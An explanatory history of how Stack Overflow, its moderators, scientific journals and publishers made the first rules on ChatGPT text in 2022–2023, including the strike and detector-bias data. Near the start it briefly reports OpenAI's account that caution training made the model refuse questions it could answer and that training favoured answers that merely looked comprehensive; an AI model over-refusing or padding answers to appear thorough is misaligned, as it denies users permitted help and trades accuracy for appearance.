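# The first rules for generative AI: how websites, journals, schools, magazines and courts reacted to ChatGPT

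## What ChatGPT changed in November 2022, and which rules already existed

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. The public could ask it for a school essay, a legal argument, a short story or the answer to a programming problem and get several fluent paragraphs within seconds, for free. The paragraphs were often wrong, and the errors were hard to detect from the style. Over the next two years, websites, scientific journals, schools, magazines and courts made rules about such text, some within days and many before anyone had much data.

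In its release post, OpenAI (2022) warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons the fault was hard to fix. ChatGPT runs on a language model, software trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. OpenAI had then tuned the model on people's rankings of its replies, but that stage of training had no source of truth for checking them. Training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. Training on answers written by people also misled the model, because the writers relied on what they knew, while the ideal reply depends on what the model has learned. OpenAI also admitted that the replies ran long, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

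Little about ChatGPT was technically new. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, one of the people who built it, said that programmers had been able to use the same basic models in their own software for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability between ChatGPT and the earlier models, and that ChatGPT was simply "more accessible and usable". A post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, found all the same kinds of mistakes as in the earlier models. According to O'Reilly's *What Are ChatGPT and Its Friends?*, the only large language model open to the public before ChatGPT was GPT-3, which had a "usable, but clunky, interface".

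OpenAI's own staff did not expect ChatGPT to gain users so quickly. According to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), some of them bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users within five days.

ChatGPT widened access to the technology, and that was enough to cause a capability shock for the institutions that received its output. A capability shock, as the term is used here, is a sudden public change in what a technology can do, one that existing rules do not fit. The word "public" matters most in that definition. A specialist could have produced a passable essay by machine in early 2022, but few teachers or editors had reason to write a rule against something that hardly any of their students or contributors did. OpenAI's assessment of the release overlooked the effect of wider access. Sandhini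 Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team did not see the model as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5, the underlying model, also generated all of its unwanted outputs. That was a sensible way to compare the two models but a poor way to estimate what a million new users would send to other people.

### Effort as a filter

Institutions that read other people's writing had long relied on the effort needed to produce it, which both limited the number of submissions and made each one informative about the person who sent it.

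*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes the academic paper as a kind of proof of work. A polished manuscript meant months of effort, and reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. Relying on these cues did little harm while writing well took a lot of work. OpenAI's trainers had rewarded one of the same cues by preferring answers that looked comprehensive.

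The best measurement of the loss comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models arrived, employers would pay considerably more for workers who sent customised applications, but afterwards they would not. They then simulated a labour market in the extreme case where written applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These percentages estimate how much hiring could change in that extreme case, rather than how much it did change.

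Institutions wanted more from writing than evidence about the writer. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, point out that a teacher may assign an essay both to find out what a student knows and to help the student learn by writing it. A text's value can also depend on how it was produced, as with an apology. They expect institutions to repair the loss of evidence first, because the people who grade, edit and judge notice it immediately, while a student's failure to learn shows up slowly and elsewhere. The loss also affects people who never used a chatbot, because an honest essay is weaker evidence once a chatbot could have written it.

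Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes the same failure at newspapers, legislatures, courts and conferences, where the difficulty of writing had limited the volume of submissions and the people receiving them could not keep up once that difficulty was gone. Mass automated submissions existed before ChatGPT. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour recall that in 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules and received millions of automated ones, though producing them then took someone who could write a script.

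### How much a group of volunteers can check

An institution's review capacity is the amount of material its moderators, editors, teachers or judges can check in a given time. For example, a hypothetical question-and-answer site with 100 volunteer moderators who each give it 30 minutes a day has 3,000 minutes of checking time a day. If a doubtful answer takes 10 minutes to check, because somebody has to run the code or look up the claim, the site's review capacity is 300 answers a day.

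One person who generates an answer a minute produces 60 in an hour, which take 600 minutes to check. In an hour, five people doing this generate enough answers to use up the whole day's checking capacity.

If an answer on the same site took 20 minutes to write by hand a month earlier, one person could write three in an hour, and moderators would need 30 minutes to check them. Filling the moderators' day would take a hundred people, each writing for an hour. In this example, checking an answer used to take half as long as writing it and now takes ten times as long. Five enthusiasts who sincerely believe they are helping are now enough to fill the moderators' day.

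The result depends heavily on the 10-minute figure. If moderators could dismiss a bad answer in one minute, as they can with crude spam, the same five people would take up a tenth of the day. But moderators can't dismiss fluent text that quickly. A co-founder of arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before publication, said that volunteers often cannot pick out machine-written manuscripts from the abstract, "or even by just skimming full text" (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2026).

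### The rules already in force

These institutions already had rules on plagiarism, authorship, legal filings and attribution. The rules all applied to machine-written text in some way, but none covered it fully.

Plagiarism rules forbade people to pass off someone else's words as their own. A chatbot is not obviously "someone else", so a student could argue about whether the rules applied. Enforcement was the larger problem, because schools relied on software that looks for overlap with existing texts, and a newly generated essay might not overlap with any. Portside's *AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem* describes an early trial by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who had his MBA students test whether a GPT model could write an essay on a topic from his course. The essays were imperfect but reasonable, and they passed Turnitin's plagiarism check.

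Scientific journals already had criteria for authorship, which generally required an author to have contributed to the work and to take responsibility for it. Editors had written these criteria to settle disputes among people, and the criteria did not directly address whether a program that had drafted half the introduction was a contributor, a tool to mention in the methods section, or something like a spelling checker, which nobody mentions.

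Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts. That duty already covered citations to cases that do not exist. The rule did not specify how thoroughly lawyers had to check a program's output, or whether they had to tell the judge they had used one.

Many websites whose users write the content already required anyone who copied text to credit the source. Text from a chatbot had no human author to credit, and a user who wrote "from ChatGPT" under every answer would have followed the rule, but moderators would still have had just as much to check.

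That last case shows a weakness in all four rules. They applied to one text at a time, after somebody had read it closely enough to become suspicious, and none limited how much a person could send.

### The image bans of autumn 2022

The nearest precedents were bans on AI-generated images, which art sites had introduced only weeks earlier. Tools such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which produce an image from a typed description, had reached the public during 2022, and art sites filled up with the results. Newgrounds, a site for animation and art, had banned images from one earlier tool in 2021, according to TechSpot's *AI-generated images are drawing bans from some art communities*, and later widened the ban to machine-made art in general. On 5 September, Fur Affinity, an art site for fans of human-like animal characters, announced that its existing ban on work without "artistic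 merit" now covered anything from an image generator, as Vice's *Furry Fandom Site Bans All AI Art* reported.

Newgrounds set a more careful rule. It kept generated art out of its main gallery, where large numbers of generated images could crowd out other work, but allowed it on users' own blogs. Artists who had drawn the characters and generated only the background could still use the gallery if they stated in the post which parts were generated.

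Getty Images, one of the largest sellers of stock photographs, followed with its own ban on 21 September, for a different reason. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, told The Verge that the copyright position of generated images was unsettled and that selling them could expose customers to legal risk. He was not worried about the number of images, saying the world was "already awash in imagery". Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* (2022) explains that American law largely shields a site that only hosts users' uploads, so long as it removes infringing ones when notified. Getty, however, chooses the pictures it licenses and promises its customers that they are legally safe, so it is responsible if one infringes copyright.

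Getty had no reliable way to enforce the ban. Peters said the company would rely on users to report generated images while it worked on filters. The Verge searched the site for "AI-generated art" on the morning of the announcement and found many examples for sale.

The stock agencies' later actions suggest that they objected to outside pictures of unknown origin but were willing to sell generated pictures whose origin they controlled. On 25 October 2022 Shutterstock, Getty's competitor, announced plans for its own image generator, in partnership with OpenAI. It continued to refuse generated images from contributors, saying that no individual could show ownership of such an image and that it could not verify which model had made it. Getty sued a maker of AI-generated images in 2023 and, as Fortune (2023) reported, launched its own generator that September, trained on its own photographs.

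The earlier rules on AI images gave institutions that dealt in text a model for their own rules and a warning about enforcement, but were less useful as a source of reasons. An answer about a database can be factually wrong in a way that a stock picture of a sunset cannot. Factual error was the first thing OpenAI had warned about, and it had hardly come up in the arguments over images.

### Kinds of rule, and what makes one improvised

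The rules that followed concern generated text, meaning text that a language model produced, even if a person later edited it. They fall into a few kinds, best distinguished by how much checking they leave to the institution.

| Kind of rule | What it does | What the institution still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids generated text or the use of the tool, wholly or for stated purposes | Whether a given text is generated |
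| Disclosure rule | Permits the tool if the user says so | The text itself, and whether people who disclose nothing are honest |
| Certification rule | Makes the user sign that a text is not generated, or that a person has checked it | Little in advance; a false signature gives grounds for a penalty later |
| Volume limit | Caps how much one person may submit in a given time, whatever the source of the text | A count of submissions, then the texts that remain |
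| Temporary closure | Stops submissions from everyone for a while | Nothing new until it reopens |
| No new rule | Leaves existing rules to cover generated text | Every text, as before |

On the illustrative site above, a ban lets a moderator delete an answer without first finding the mistake in it. That saves time only if the moderator can recognise generated text in less than 10 minutes, and it is fair only if the moderator is usually right. Moderators can enforce a limit of two answers per person per day without recognising generated text. Under that limit, it would take 150 people instead of five to fill the moderators' day, but the limit would also restrict the site's most productive honest contributors. Requiring disclosure reduces the workload by almost nothing, and an institution that chooses it usually has another aim, such as protecting a reader's right to know.

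An improvised rule is one that an institution makes quickly for a new situation, either outside its usual process or before it has gathered evidence. Fur Affinity's reading of "artistic merit" appears to be one, because the site turned a phrase about quality into a rule about tools by announcement. A quick decision is not improvised if a committee makes it with good data and a regular vote. An improvised rule is also not necessarily mistaken. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, but how it made that decision doesn't determine whether the ban was right. A rule stops being improvised if the institution later reviews it through its ordinary procedure, with evidence, and adopts it again, even word for word.

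## December 2022: Stack Overflow bans generated answers, and its moderators strike to keep the ban

Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, which a single company runs. Programmers post questions there, other programmers answer them, and readers vote on the answers. Votes earn the author reputation points, and people with enough points can edit, close or delete posts. Each site's users also elect a few volunteer moderators, who can suspend people. After consulting the company, Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after its release.

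### The argument for the ban

Stack Overflow's moderators explained the ban in a notice on the forum where users discuss the site's rules. Their first reason was that ChatGPT was right too rarely, though they gave no figure. They wrote that posting its answers therefore did substantial harm to people who came to the site for correct ones.

People post wrong answers to Stack Overflow every day and other users vote them down, so inaccuracy alone would hardly have called for a new rule. But ChatGPT's wrong answers looked as if they might be good, and they took almost no effort to produce. Many of the people trying the tool lacked the expertise or willingness to check its answers, and they posted thousands of them. Finding the fault in one often took a close reading by somebody who knew the subject well. The moderators wrote that the load had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation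 infrastructure". On the day of the ban, one user commented that people who had written only a few answers in years were now posting more than 50 in less than a day.

The moderators concluded that they had to act against users rather than individual posts. They would sanction anyone they believed to have posted ChatGPT's output after the notice, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". This saves moderators work. Suppose a user has posted 50 answers in a day and a moderator recognises the first three as generated. If the rule were only against bad answers, somebody would still have to read the other 47 and find out what is wrong with each. The ban lets the moderator suspend the user straight away. However, it also removes some correct answers, and it treats a person who tested every line of ChatGPT's code the same as one who tested none.

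Enforcing the clause also depends on recognising generated text. One of the most popular replies to the notice called this the "big gaping question". The user who posted it could tell from the sudden mass of plausible answers that something was going on, but knew of no way to be sure about any single answer, and asked whether users should report a correct one on a hunch. The moderators had no good reply in December, and the same question led to a strike six months later.

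ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported that the rule was temporary and meant to slow the rise in generated answers. The moderators chose the word "temporary" deliberately. Only those who happened to be on the site that weekend had taken part in the decision, and they felt they "didn't have the right to impose a permanent policy in this manner". They did feel responsible for keeping the site working while its users discussed the matter and the company decided what it wanted for the whole network.

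The moderators later dropped the label. Readers had given the notice a net score of more than 5,000 votes, which the moderators took as overwhelming consensus. The notice was popular, but the vote had no closing date, the people who vote on such notices are mostly the site's committed users, and nobody had measured how often ChatGPT was wrong. The moderators also extended the text. It now covers other language models and forbids users to have a chatbot reword their own answers, with an exemption only for a user's own profile.

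### Slowing everyone down

On the day of the ban, another user proposed limiting the volume of answers. The user agreed that generated answers were draining the site's review capacity, but blamed people who posted many of them quickly to collect reputation points rather than the individual answers.

At the time, a user with fewer than 125 reputation points had to wait three minutes between answers. Users with more points could post about once a minute before the site asked them to prove they were human. The proposal would have made low-reputation users wait at least an hour, or limited them to perhaps two answers a day, and set a milder limit for users with moderate reputation. Its author argued that a good answer takes time anyway, because the writer has to understand the question, look for duplicates, read documentation and try out the solution.

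Other users objected that waiting does not make anyone check anything, so a careless user could still post ten bad answers a day. They also said the limit would punish honest people, such as an expert who could write several good answers in a free hour and may not have another that week. One commenter suggested that a daily cap would be less harsh than a fixed wait, since the expert could answer several questions in one sitting.

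The company adopted part of the idea. By 8 December, eight days after ChatGPT's release, it had raised the wait between answers for users with fewer than 125 points from 3 minutes to 30, which cut the most they could post from 20 answers an hour to two. Unlike the ban, this limit did not require anyone to judge whether a person or a program had written an answer.

### Different rules on different sites

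The company let each of the other sites in its network choose its own rule on generated text. The one condition was that generated text does not count as the user's own work, even where a site allows it, and the user must credit it as they would a quotation. The company later added that condition to its code of conduct.

MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, bans generated mathematics but allows help with language. Under *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, as it stood in October 2025, moderators will probably delete a post if they judge its mathematical content to be generated. Users may have a chatbot translate a post or polish its grammar, but should say so. The policy gave two main reasons. One was that the models of the day could not consistently answer questions that are hard even for leading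 experts. The other was that people who ask on MathOverflow want a reply from an actual expert and probably already have access to a chatbot.

Server Fault, a site for people who look after computer servers, allows generated text if the user marks which parts are generated and names the tool, according to a November 2025 copy of its page of the same title. The stated purpose is to let readers decide how far to trust a post, or whether to read it at all. To limit bulk posting, the site can treat frequent posting of generated text as disruption, even when the user has credited all of it.

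Stack Overflow remains stricter than either. A programmer who writes English as a second language and asks a chatbot to tidy an answer breaks Stack Overflow's rule, but can follow MathOverflow's rule by adding a sentence.

Stack Overflow's reasons for the ban have also changed. By November 2025, its help page gave three: readers expect answers that a human wrote and checked, people who want an AI's answer can get one themselves, and language models cite their sources badly or invent them. The list doesn't include the thousands of posts or the exhausted volunteers of December 2022. The second reason would hold even if every generated answer were correct, so the ban no longer depends entirely on ChatGPT's error rate.

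### The instruction of 29 May 2023

In early 2023 Stack Overflow's moderators enforced the ban strictly. The company had allowed them to suspend a user for 30 days at the first offence, without the usual warning. On 29 May it withdrew this permission, and nearly everything else they had been using to enforce the ban, in an instruction posted on a private forum for moderators.

Stack Exchange (2023) based the instruction on tests of detectors, programs that estimate whether a text is generated. Staff ran detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors wrongly marked 32% as generated, give or take six points. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced the error rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

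Staff had also compared each country's share of the suspensions for generated text with its share of activity on the site. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many suspensions as its activity would predict, Bangladesh 2.7 times and India 1.75 times. The United States, Britain, Sweden and Australia had about 0.6 times as many as predicted. The company pointed to research in which detectors mistook the English of non-native speakers for machine output, and concluded that moderators using the tools were unintentionally repeating this bias.

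These findings supported an order to stop using detectors, but the company also ruled out the moderators' own judgement. It argued that people had learned what ChatGPT "sounds like" partly from the verdicts of faulty detectors, so their instincts were unreliable too. Moderators could not rely on structural similarities between a user's answers, because these might be habits of non-native writers, and they could treat an implausible posting speed only as a reason to check the answers' quality. The only evidence they could accept was an admission by the user, which they were not to ask for. Text that someone had obviously pasted without reading, such as a mention of the model's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission.

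Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting bad answers, but they first had to establish that the answers were bad, which was the work the December ban was meant to spare them. The instruction also made the network's plagiarism rule hard to enforce. Generated text without credit counted as plagiarism, but moderators could now establish that a text was generated only if the user said so, and a user who said so in the post had given the credit. The company conceded that it was leaving enforcement "in pretty rough shape".

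On 30 May the company published a shorter version for the public. Moderators could not explain the differences between the two because the longer text was confidential, and the company later acknowledged that these differences had caused confusion. Some users insisted that Stack Overflow's ban had not changed. Officially they were right, since the company had changed only what counted as proof, but the standard of proof determines most of what a ban on generated text does.

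### The strike, and the company's figures

On 5 June 2023 moderators and users across the network declared a strike. In an open letter they said they would stop moderating until the company let them enforce the bans again. According to DevClass, the letter complained that the new policy kept moderators from checking quality and that the company had imposed it without proper consultation. The volunteers who ran SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network, switched it off.

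The moderators were unpaid volunteers, so the force of their strike depended on how quickly work piled up. A moderator interviewed for *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the dispute, said that most sites could manage for five days without moderators, but that Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. The organisers began in a private chat channel for moderators, then opened a public one to bring in ordinary users, who stopped asking questions, answering them and voting.

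Within days of the start of the strike, the company released more of its evidence in *GPT on the platform*, by Philippe, its head of community. Philippe focused on users who post three or more answers in a week. These frequent answerers used to write about half of all answers on Stack Overflow. Before the ban, moderators suspended about 0.4% of them within three weeks of their posting that often. After the ban, the share rose to 6.6% and stayed there. The number of frequent answerers had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, although plenty of questions remained for them to answer.

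A new offence would be expected to increase suspensions, so the rise proves little. The company's better argument was that suspensions had held steady while generated answers became rare. It estimated the number of generated answers from drafts. The site automatically saves a draft a few seconds after a user stops typing, so someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than someone who writes it in the answer box. Plenty of honest users also leave few drafts, so the method can't be used to judge one person, but a shift in the overall proportion can show roughly how many people are pasting. By this measure, generated answers had fallen from around 700 a week in early 2023 to between 70 and 100. Even if each user suspended in a week had posted only three generated answers, there should have been at least 330 that week.

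The gap between 100 and 330 is the strongest evidence that moderators were suspending innocent people, but it has at least two weaknesses. Users who had learned to paste a generated answer and then edit it would leave more drafts, so the estimate would miss them. The company accepted that some such change in behaviour was possible but thought the evidence for it was weak. The figure of 330 also assumes that each user it counts posted generated answers in every week that the calculation includes. Someone who answered questions for three weeks and was caught in the third is counted in all three, even if they wrote the first two weeks' answers themselves.

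The country figures show bias only if people in every country used ChatGPT at about the same rate. People who find it hard to write in English have more reason to use a chatbot, and after the private instruction became public, a commenter on it suggested that some countries might simply have more enthusiasts. A moderator replied that the possible bias deserved a proper investigation, which only the company could carry out, because only it could match large numbers of users to countries.

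Neither set of figures measured how often moderators were wrong. The 32% was an error rate for software, and moderators objected that they relied mainly on signs they had learned to look for, as Wu and colleagues found in the public discussions. Philippe admitted that the company could not list any cases in which it knew that a moderator had made a mistake. Its working assumption was that people, including its own staff, cannot reliably tell generated text from human text. Staff could report that they had received many appeals against suspension and often could not confirm the moderator's decision, a problem they almost never had with other offences.

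That is a fair reason to worry about a system of punishment, but it doesn't show that many of the suspensions were wrong, and the company granted that the proportion might be small. Two months later, a user commenting on the policy that ended the dispute wrote that they had still seen no compelling evidence that moderators made more mistakes when suspending people for generated text than for other reasons.

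### The settlement of 2 August

Three representatives of the strikers and three of the company negotiated for several weeks on a private chat server that neither side fully controlled. In late July the company met one of the strikers' demands by publishing the 29 May instruction in full. The two sides announced an agreement on 2 August 2023.

Moderators can now remove a post as generated if it shows one strong sign or several weak ones. A strong sign almost certainly comes from a language model and does not occur in human writing. A weak sign is common in generated text but less conclusive. Stack Exchange adopted this standard a few days later as an interim policy and withdrew the May instruction. Moderators do not have to record the signs for each deletion, but they must be able to name them if staff ask, so that the company can check an appeal. Penalties again start with a warning. Philippe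 also apologised to moderators who had read the May text as an accusation of racism. The negotiators had recommended the apology but not required it.

The moderators asked to keep the signs secret, because a published list would show people what to edit out. The strike was partly about secret instructions, but the list's existence and purpose are public, and the agreement sets rules for what can be kept private. Staff may not order moderators to do anything that affects other users unless a public policy supports the order. They may keep the details of enforcement private where publishing them would help people evade a rule, and may give private guidance to an individual moderator whose conduct they are reviewing.

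The agreement also requires that moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy and have it revised before it takes effect. Either of these two terms would have stopped the instruction of 29 May, which moderators received privately and which took effect immediately.

Among the smaller terms, the company promised to show a warning to users who paste text into the answer box, because a significant share of the people moderators had warned or suspended had not known about the ban. It also agreed to test how well moderators recognise generated text, a measurement neither side had in June. The negotiators outlined a way for moderators to find the company in breach of its agreement with them. Under the provisional thresholds, a fifth of the network's 541 moderators would have to vote, and nine-tenths of those voting would have to agree.

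The striking moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and the other participants voted 130 to 7 to end it. The call to strike ended on 7 August.

### Older grievances

Most of these terms concern how the company makes rules, and only some concern AI. Wu and colleagues argue that the strike had been building for years. They analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum, posted from June 2023 to September 2024, and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Interviewees repeatedly brought up 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica Cellio, without warning and for reasons it never made clear, and several other moderators resigned in protest. In *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, jlericson (2023) also starts the strike's history with Cellio's removal and the emails an employee sent to a reporter a few days later, alleging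 that Cellio had broken the code of conduct. Under the settlement, the company's community team must now approve any comment to the press about moderation.

Interviewees also complained that the company made vague announcements and had not improved its tools as the network grew. In 2023 it paused regular releases of the "data dump", a free copy of everything users had written, and planned to charge for some automated access to the sites. Contributors had written their answers on the understanding that anyone could reuse them. One former moderator told the researchers that if the AI problem had come up in 2015, "I don't think a strike would have occurred".

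That is one person's guess, made more than a year later, about how things might have gone differently. The researchers contacted 195 people to get 14 interviews and recruited partly through the moderators' own chat server, so they probably heard more from people with strong feelings about the company. But the terms of the settlement support that guess. Strikers who cared only about generated answers could have settled for the rule on strong and weak signs. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the strike as a conflict over power between a company and its users, which generated text brought into the open.

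The agreement did not restore everyone's trust, and some contributors moved to Codidact, a similar non-profit site that critics of the company had started after the events of 2019. Codidact stayed small, and one of its supporters told Wu and colleagues that "communities fragment."

### What the ban did to the answers

The moderators had wanted to protect the quality of answers. The study *Unraveling the Impact* tests whether the ban did so by comparing Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum for programming questions, before and after the ban. Its method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on AskProgramming from the change on Stack Overflow over the same period. To use invented numbers, if the average answer grew by 20 words on Stack Overflow and by 5 on AskProgramming, the estimated effect of the ban would be 15 words. The method assumes that the two forums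 would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

Compared with those on AskProgramming, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex in language and more positive in tone after the ban, and they received more upvotes. The researchers found no discernible change in how people wrote questions. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggested that fewer newcomers were contributing.

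The researchers attribute the better answers to contributors working harder to show what they know when a site forbids generated text. They supported this with an experiment in which 440 people responded to a described scenario, and with data from Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT. The Italian data are a useful check because Stack Overflow's moderators acted five days after ChatGPT's release, so the period before their ban is almost the same as the period before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT drew people away from Stack Overflow faster than from a more conversational forum on Reddit, the comparison between the two would count some of that loss as an effect of the ban. The longer wait for new users, which began three days after the ban, would also have reduced the number of answers.

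For these reasons the findings on quality are more convincing than those on volume. But an upvote shows only that a reader liked an answer, and the moderators complained in December 2022 that ChatGPT's answers looked good but were wrong. Neither length nor votes can show whether the answers that replaced them were right more often.

Generative AI itself may have driven away the frequent answerers whose disappearance the company had linked to suspensions. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). He found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, and that generative AI appeared to be hastening their departure. If so, many of the users the company was missing in June 2023 might have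 left even without suspensions.

### The OpenAI partnership and the ban in 2026

In 2024 the company formed a partnership with OpenAI that covered the use of Stack Overflow's content. Some users deleted their answers to keep ChatGPT from learning from them, and the company suspended those users. The blog post *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* quotes a press report that described them as outraged by a "rapid flip-flop" on AI. The blogger thought the deal was all about money.

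The company had not reversed the ban, though, so OpenAI could use the answers of people who still could not post ChatGPT's on Stack Overflow. Those who had struck to protect the site understandably resented this lopsided arrangement. Keeping the ban was consistent with the company's commercial interests, because answers written and checked by people are worth more to a developer of language models than text from another model. The same division reappeared in 2025, when the company launched AI Assist, a chatbot that draws on the network's posts and fills gaps with generated text. That December, a user asked how this fitted with a help page on which the site declines to provide AI answers, and others replied that the ban concerns only what users post.

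On 29 July 2026 Stack Overflow's *Policy* was still titled "Generative AI (e.g., ChatGPT) is banned". By then the site was receiving far fewer questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), using the network's public database, counts 207,169 new questions in March 2014, the peak month, 109,120 in November 2022, 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026. The monthly count had therefore fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT existed. The September 2026 figure is about 32 questions a day for the entire site, whereas in December 2022, by one commenter's account, single users were posting more than 50 answers in less than a day. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reported the response of the company's senior vice-president for community, who said that predictions of the site's death confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of that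 knowledge.

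## January 2023: scientific journals decide that a chatbot cannot be an author

Scientific journals made rules about ChatGPT within two months of its release. Their editors had only about four papers as evidence, while Stack Overflow's moderators had thousands of suspect answers. The editors worried first about the papers' author lists.

On 26 January 2023, Nature's news team described four papers that credited an AI model as an author, in Stokel-Walker's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*. One was a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) about medical education, with ChatGPT as one of 12 authors. Another was an editorial in the journal Nurse Education in Practice, whose editor-in-chief said the credit was published by mistake because editorials go through a different system from research papers. The third was a perspective article in Oncoscience, on which Alex Zhavoronkov,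 who runs a drug-discovery company, had listed ChatGPT as co-author. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a neurobiologist in Gothenburg, had posted the fourth in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, with the earlier model GPT-3 as co-author. One journal rejected it after review, and a second accepted it with GPT-3 still listed as an author.

Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, which hosted the medical preprint, said that people had listed pets and fictional characters as authors before, and that catching them was "a checking issue rather than a policy issue". Other publishers still wanted a policy. Taylor & Francis was reviewing its authorship policy, although it had not received any papers that credited ChatGPT.

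### The accountability ground

Most editors who refused to accept a chatbot as an author gave some version of the same argument, the accountability ground:

1. An author must approve the text, answer for its errors and sign the agreements that publication requires.
2. A program can do none of these things.
3. So a program cannot be an author.

Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of Nature, stressed that an author must answer for the work. Steinn Sigurdsson, the scientific director of arXiv, stressed that software can't consent to terms of use or grant anyone the right to distribute a paper. Matt Hodgkinson, a research-integrity manager in Britain, told Stokel-Walker that ChatGPT might well meet the other usual test of authorship, a significant scholarly contribution. He objected to listing it because it couldn't agree to be an author or take responsibility.

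The second premise is about consequences. When a paper turns out to be wrong, a journal can write to the author's university, demand the data or refuse the author's next submission. Although ChatGPT will type "I approve the final version" when asked, none of these measures has any effect on a chatbot.

Journals don't always apply the first premise strictly. In a paper with many authors, the statistician may answer only for the statistics, and Hodgkinson allowed for that. Journals also publish papers by people who died before they could approve the final draft. These exceptions do little to support listing a chatbot as an author, because in each case a living person still answers for the paper.

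The accountability argument does not rule out using a chatbot. A scientist who puts her name to a paragraph is responsible for it whether she wrote it herself, paid a translator or had ChatGPT draft it. Som Biswas, a radiologist in Tennessee, used ChatGPT to write 16 articles in four months, five of which appeared in four journals, according to MDedge. He could approve the articles, sign the forms and take the blame, which is enough to meet the accountability requirement, though readers may doubt that anyone can check articles properly at that speed. An editor who wants to forbid generated text needs another reason, either that the text is not the author's own or that people don't check what they haven't written.

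### Science bans generated text and Springer Nature asks for a note

In a Science editorial published on 26 January 2023, Holden Thorp, who edits the Science family of journals, announced that papers could not include text, figures, images or graphics from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Violations would count as scientific misconduct, like doctored images and plagiarism. He exempted data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI as part of their research.

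Thorp's first argument was about originality. Authors had for years signed a licence certifying that their work was "an original", and he said that text from ChatGPT is not original because it is "plagiarized from ChatGPT". This is odd in an editorial that also denies ChatGPT can be an author, since plagiarism normally takes credit from someone. Perhaps he meant that the text deceives readers about its source even if nobody loses credit, but an acknowledgement would end that deception. Thorp had made nearly the same point to Stokel-Walker, saying that generated text "without proper citation" could count as plagiarism. His ban nevertheless made no exception for cited text.

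His second argument is better. He wrote that most of the misconduct his journals deal with comes from too little human attention, as when co-authors fail to look closely at an altered image. A tool that produces finished paragraphs gives people one more reason not to look closely. But this is an argument for requiring authors to check the text, and the ban applied even to those who had checked every word.

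Thorp also cited a study in which academic reviewers caught only 63% of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written. He used the figure to show the danger, but it also suggests that the ban would be hard to enforce. If Science's reviewers did no better, they would miss more than a third of generated abstracts, and the authors most likely to be penalized would be those who admitted using ChatGPT. The fear at the time, as Chemistry World reported from the annual meeting of Science's publisher, was that fake papers would enter the literature, but someone who fakes a paper has already accepted the risk of a misconduct finding.

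Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, refused to accept AI authors because they cannot be held accountable, but it let researchers use the tools. Skipper said researchers should document that use in the methods or acknowledgements. Elsevier took a similar position. Springer Nature had nearly 3,000 journals and Elsevier about 2,800, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*, so a disclosure rule covered far more of the literature than Science's ban did. Of the publishers' policies Purdy compared in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, only Science's had forbidden generated text.

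Some researchers thought the editors had addressed the easy question. *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), published in The Scholarly Kitchen that March, pointed out that few scientists wanted to credit a chatbot as a co-author, while many wanted to know whether they could use one to develop and write their papers. The complaint is a little unfair to Springer Nature and Elsevier, which had said they could. But the instruction to "document the use" left much unclear, such as whether an author had to mention a chatbot that had corrected the grammar.

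### The editors' associations

Most journals are too small to write a policy from scratch, so they look to a few associations for one. These associations all refused to accept AI as an author, but they disagreed about AI-generated text.

| Date in 2023 | Who made the rule | What authors had to do about generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) | Explain how they used a chatbot and answer for its output |
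| 26 January | Science journals | Leave it out |
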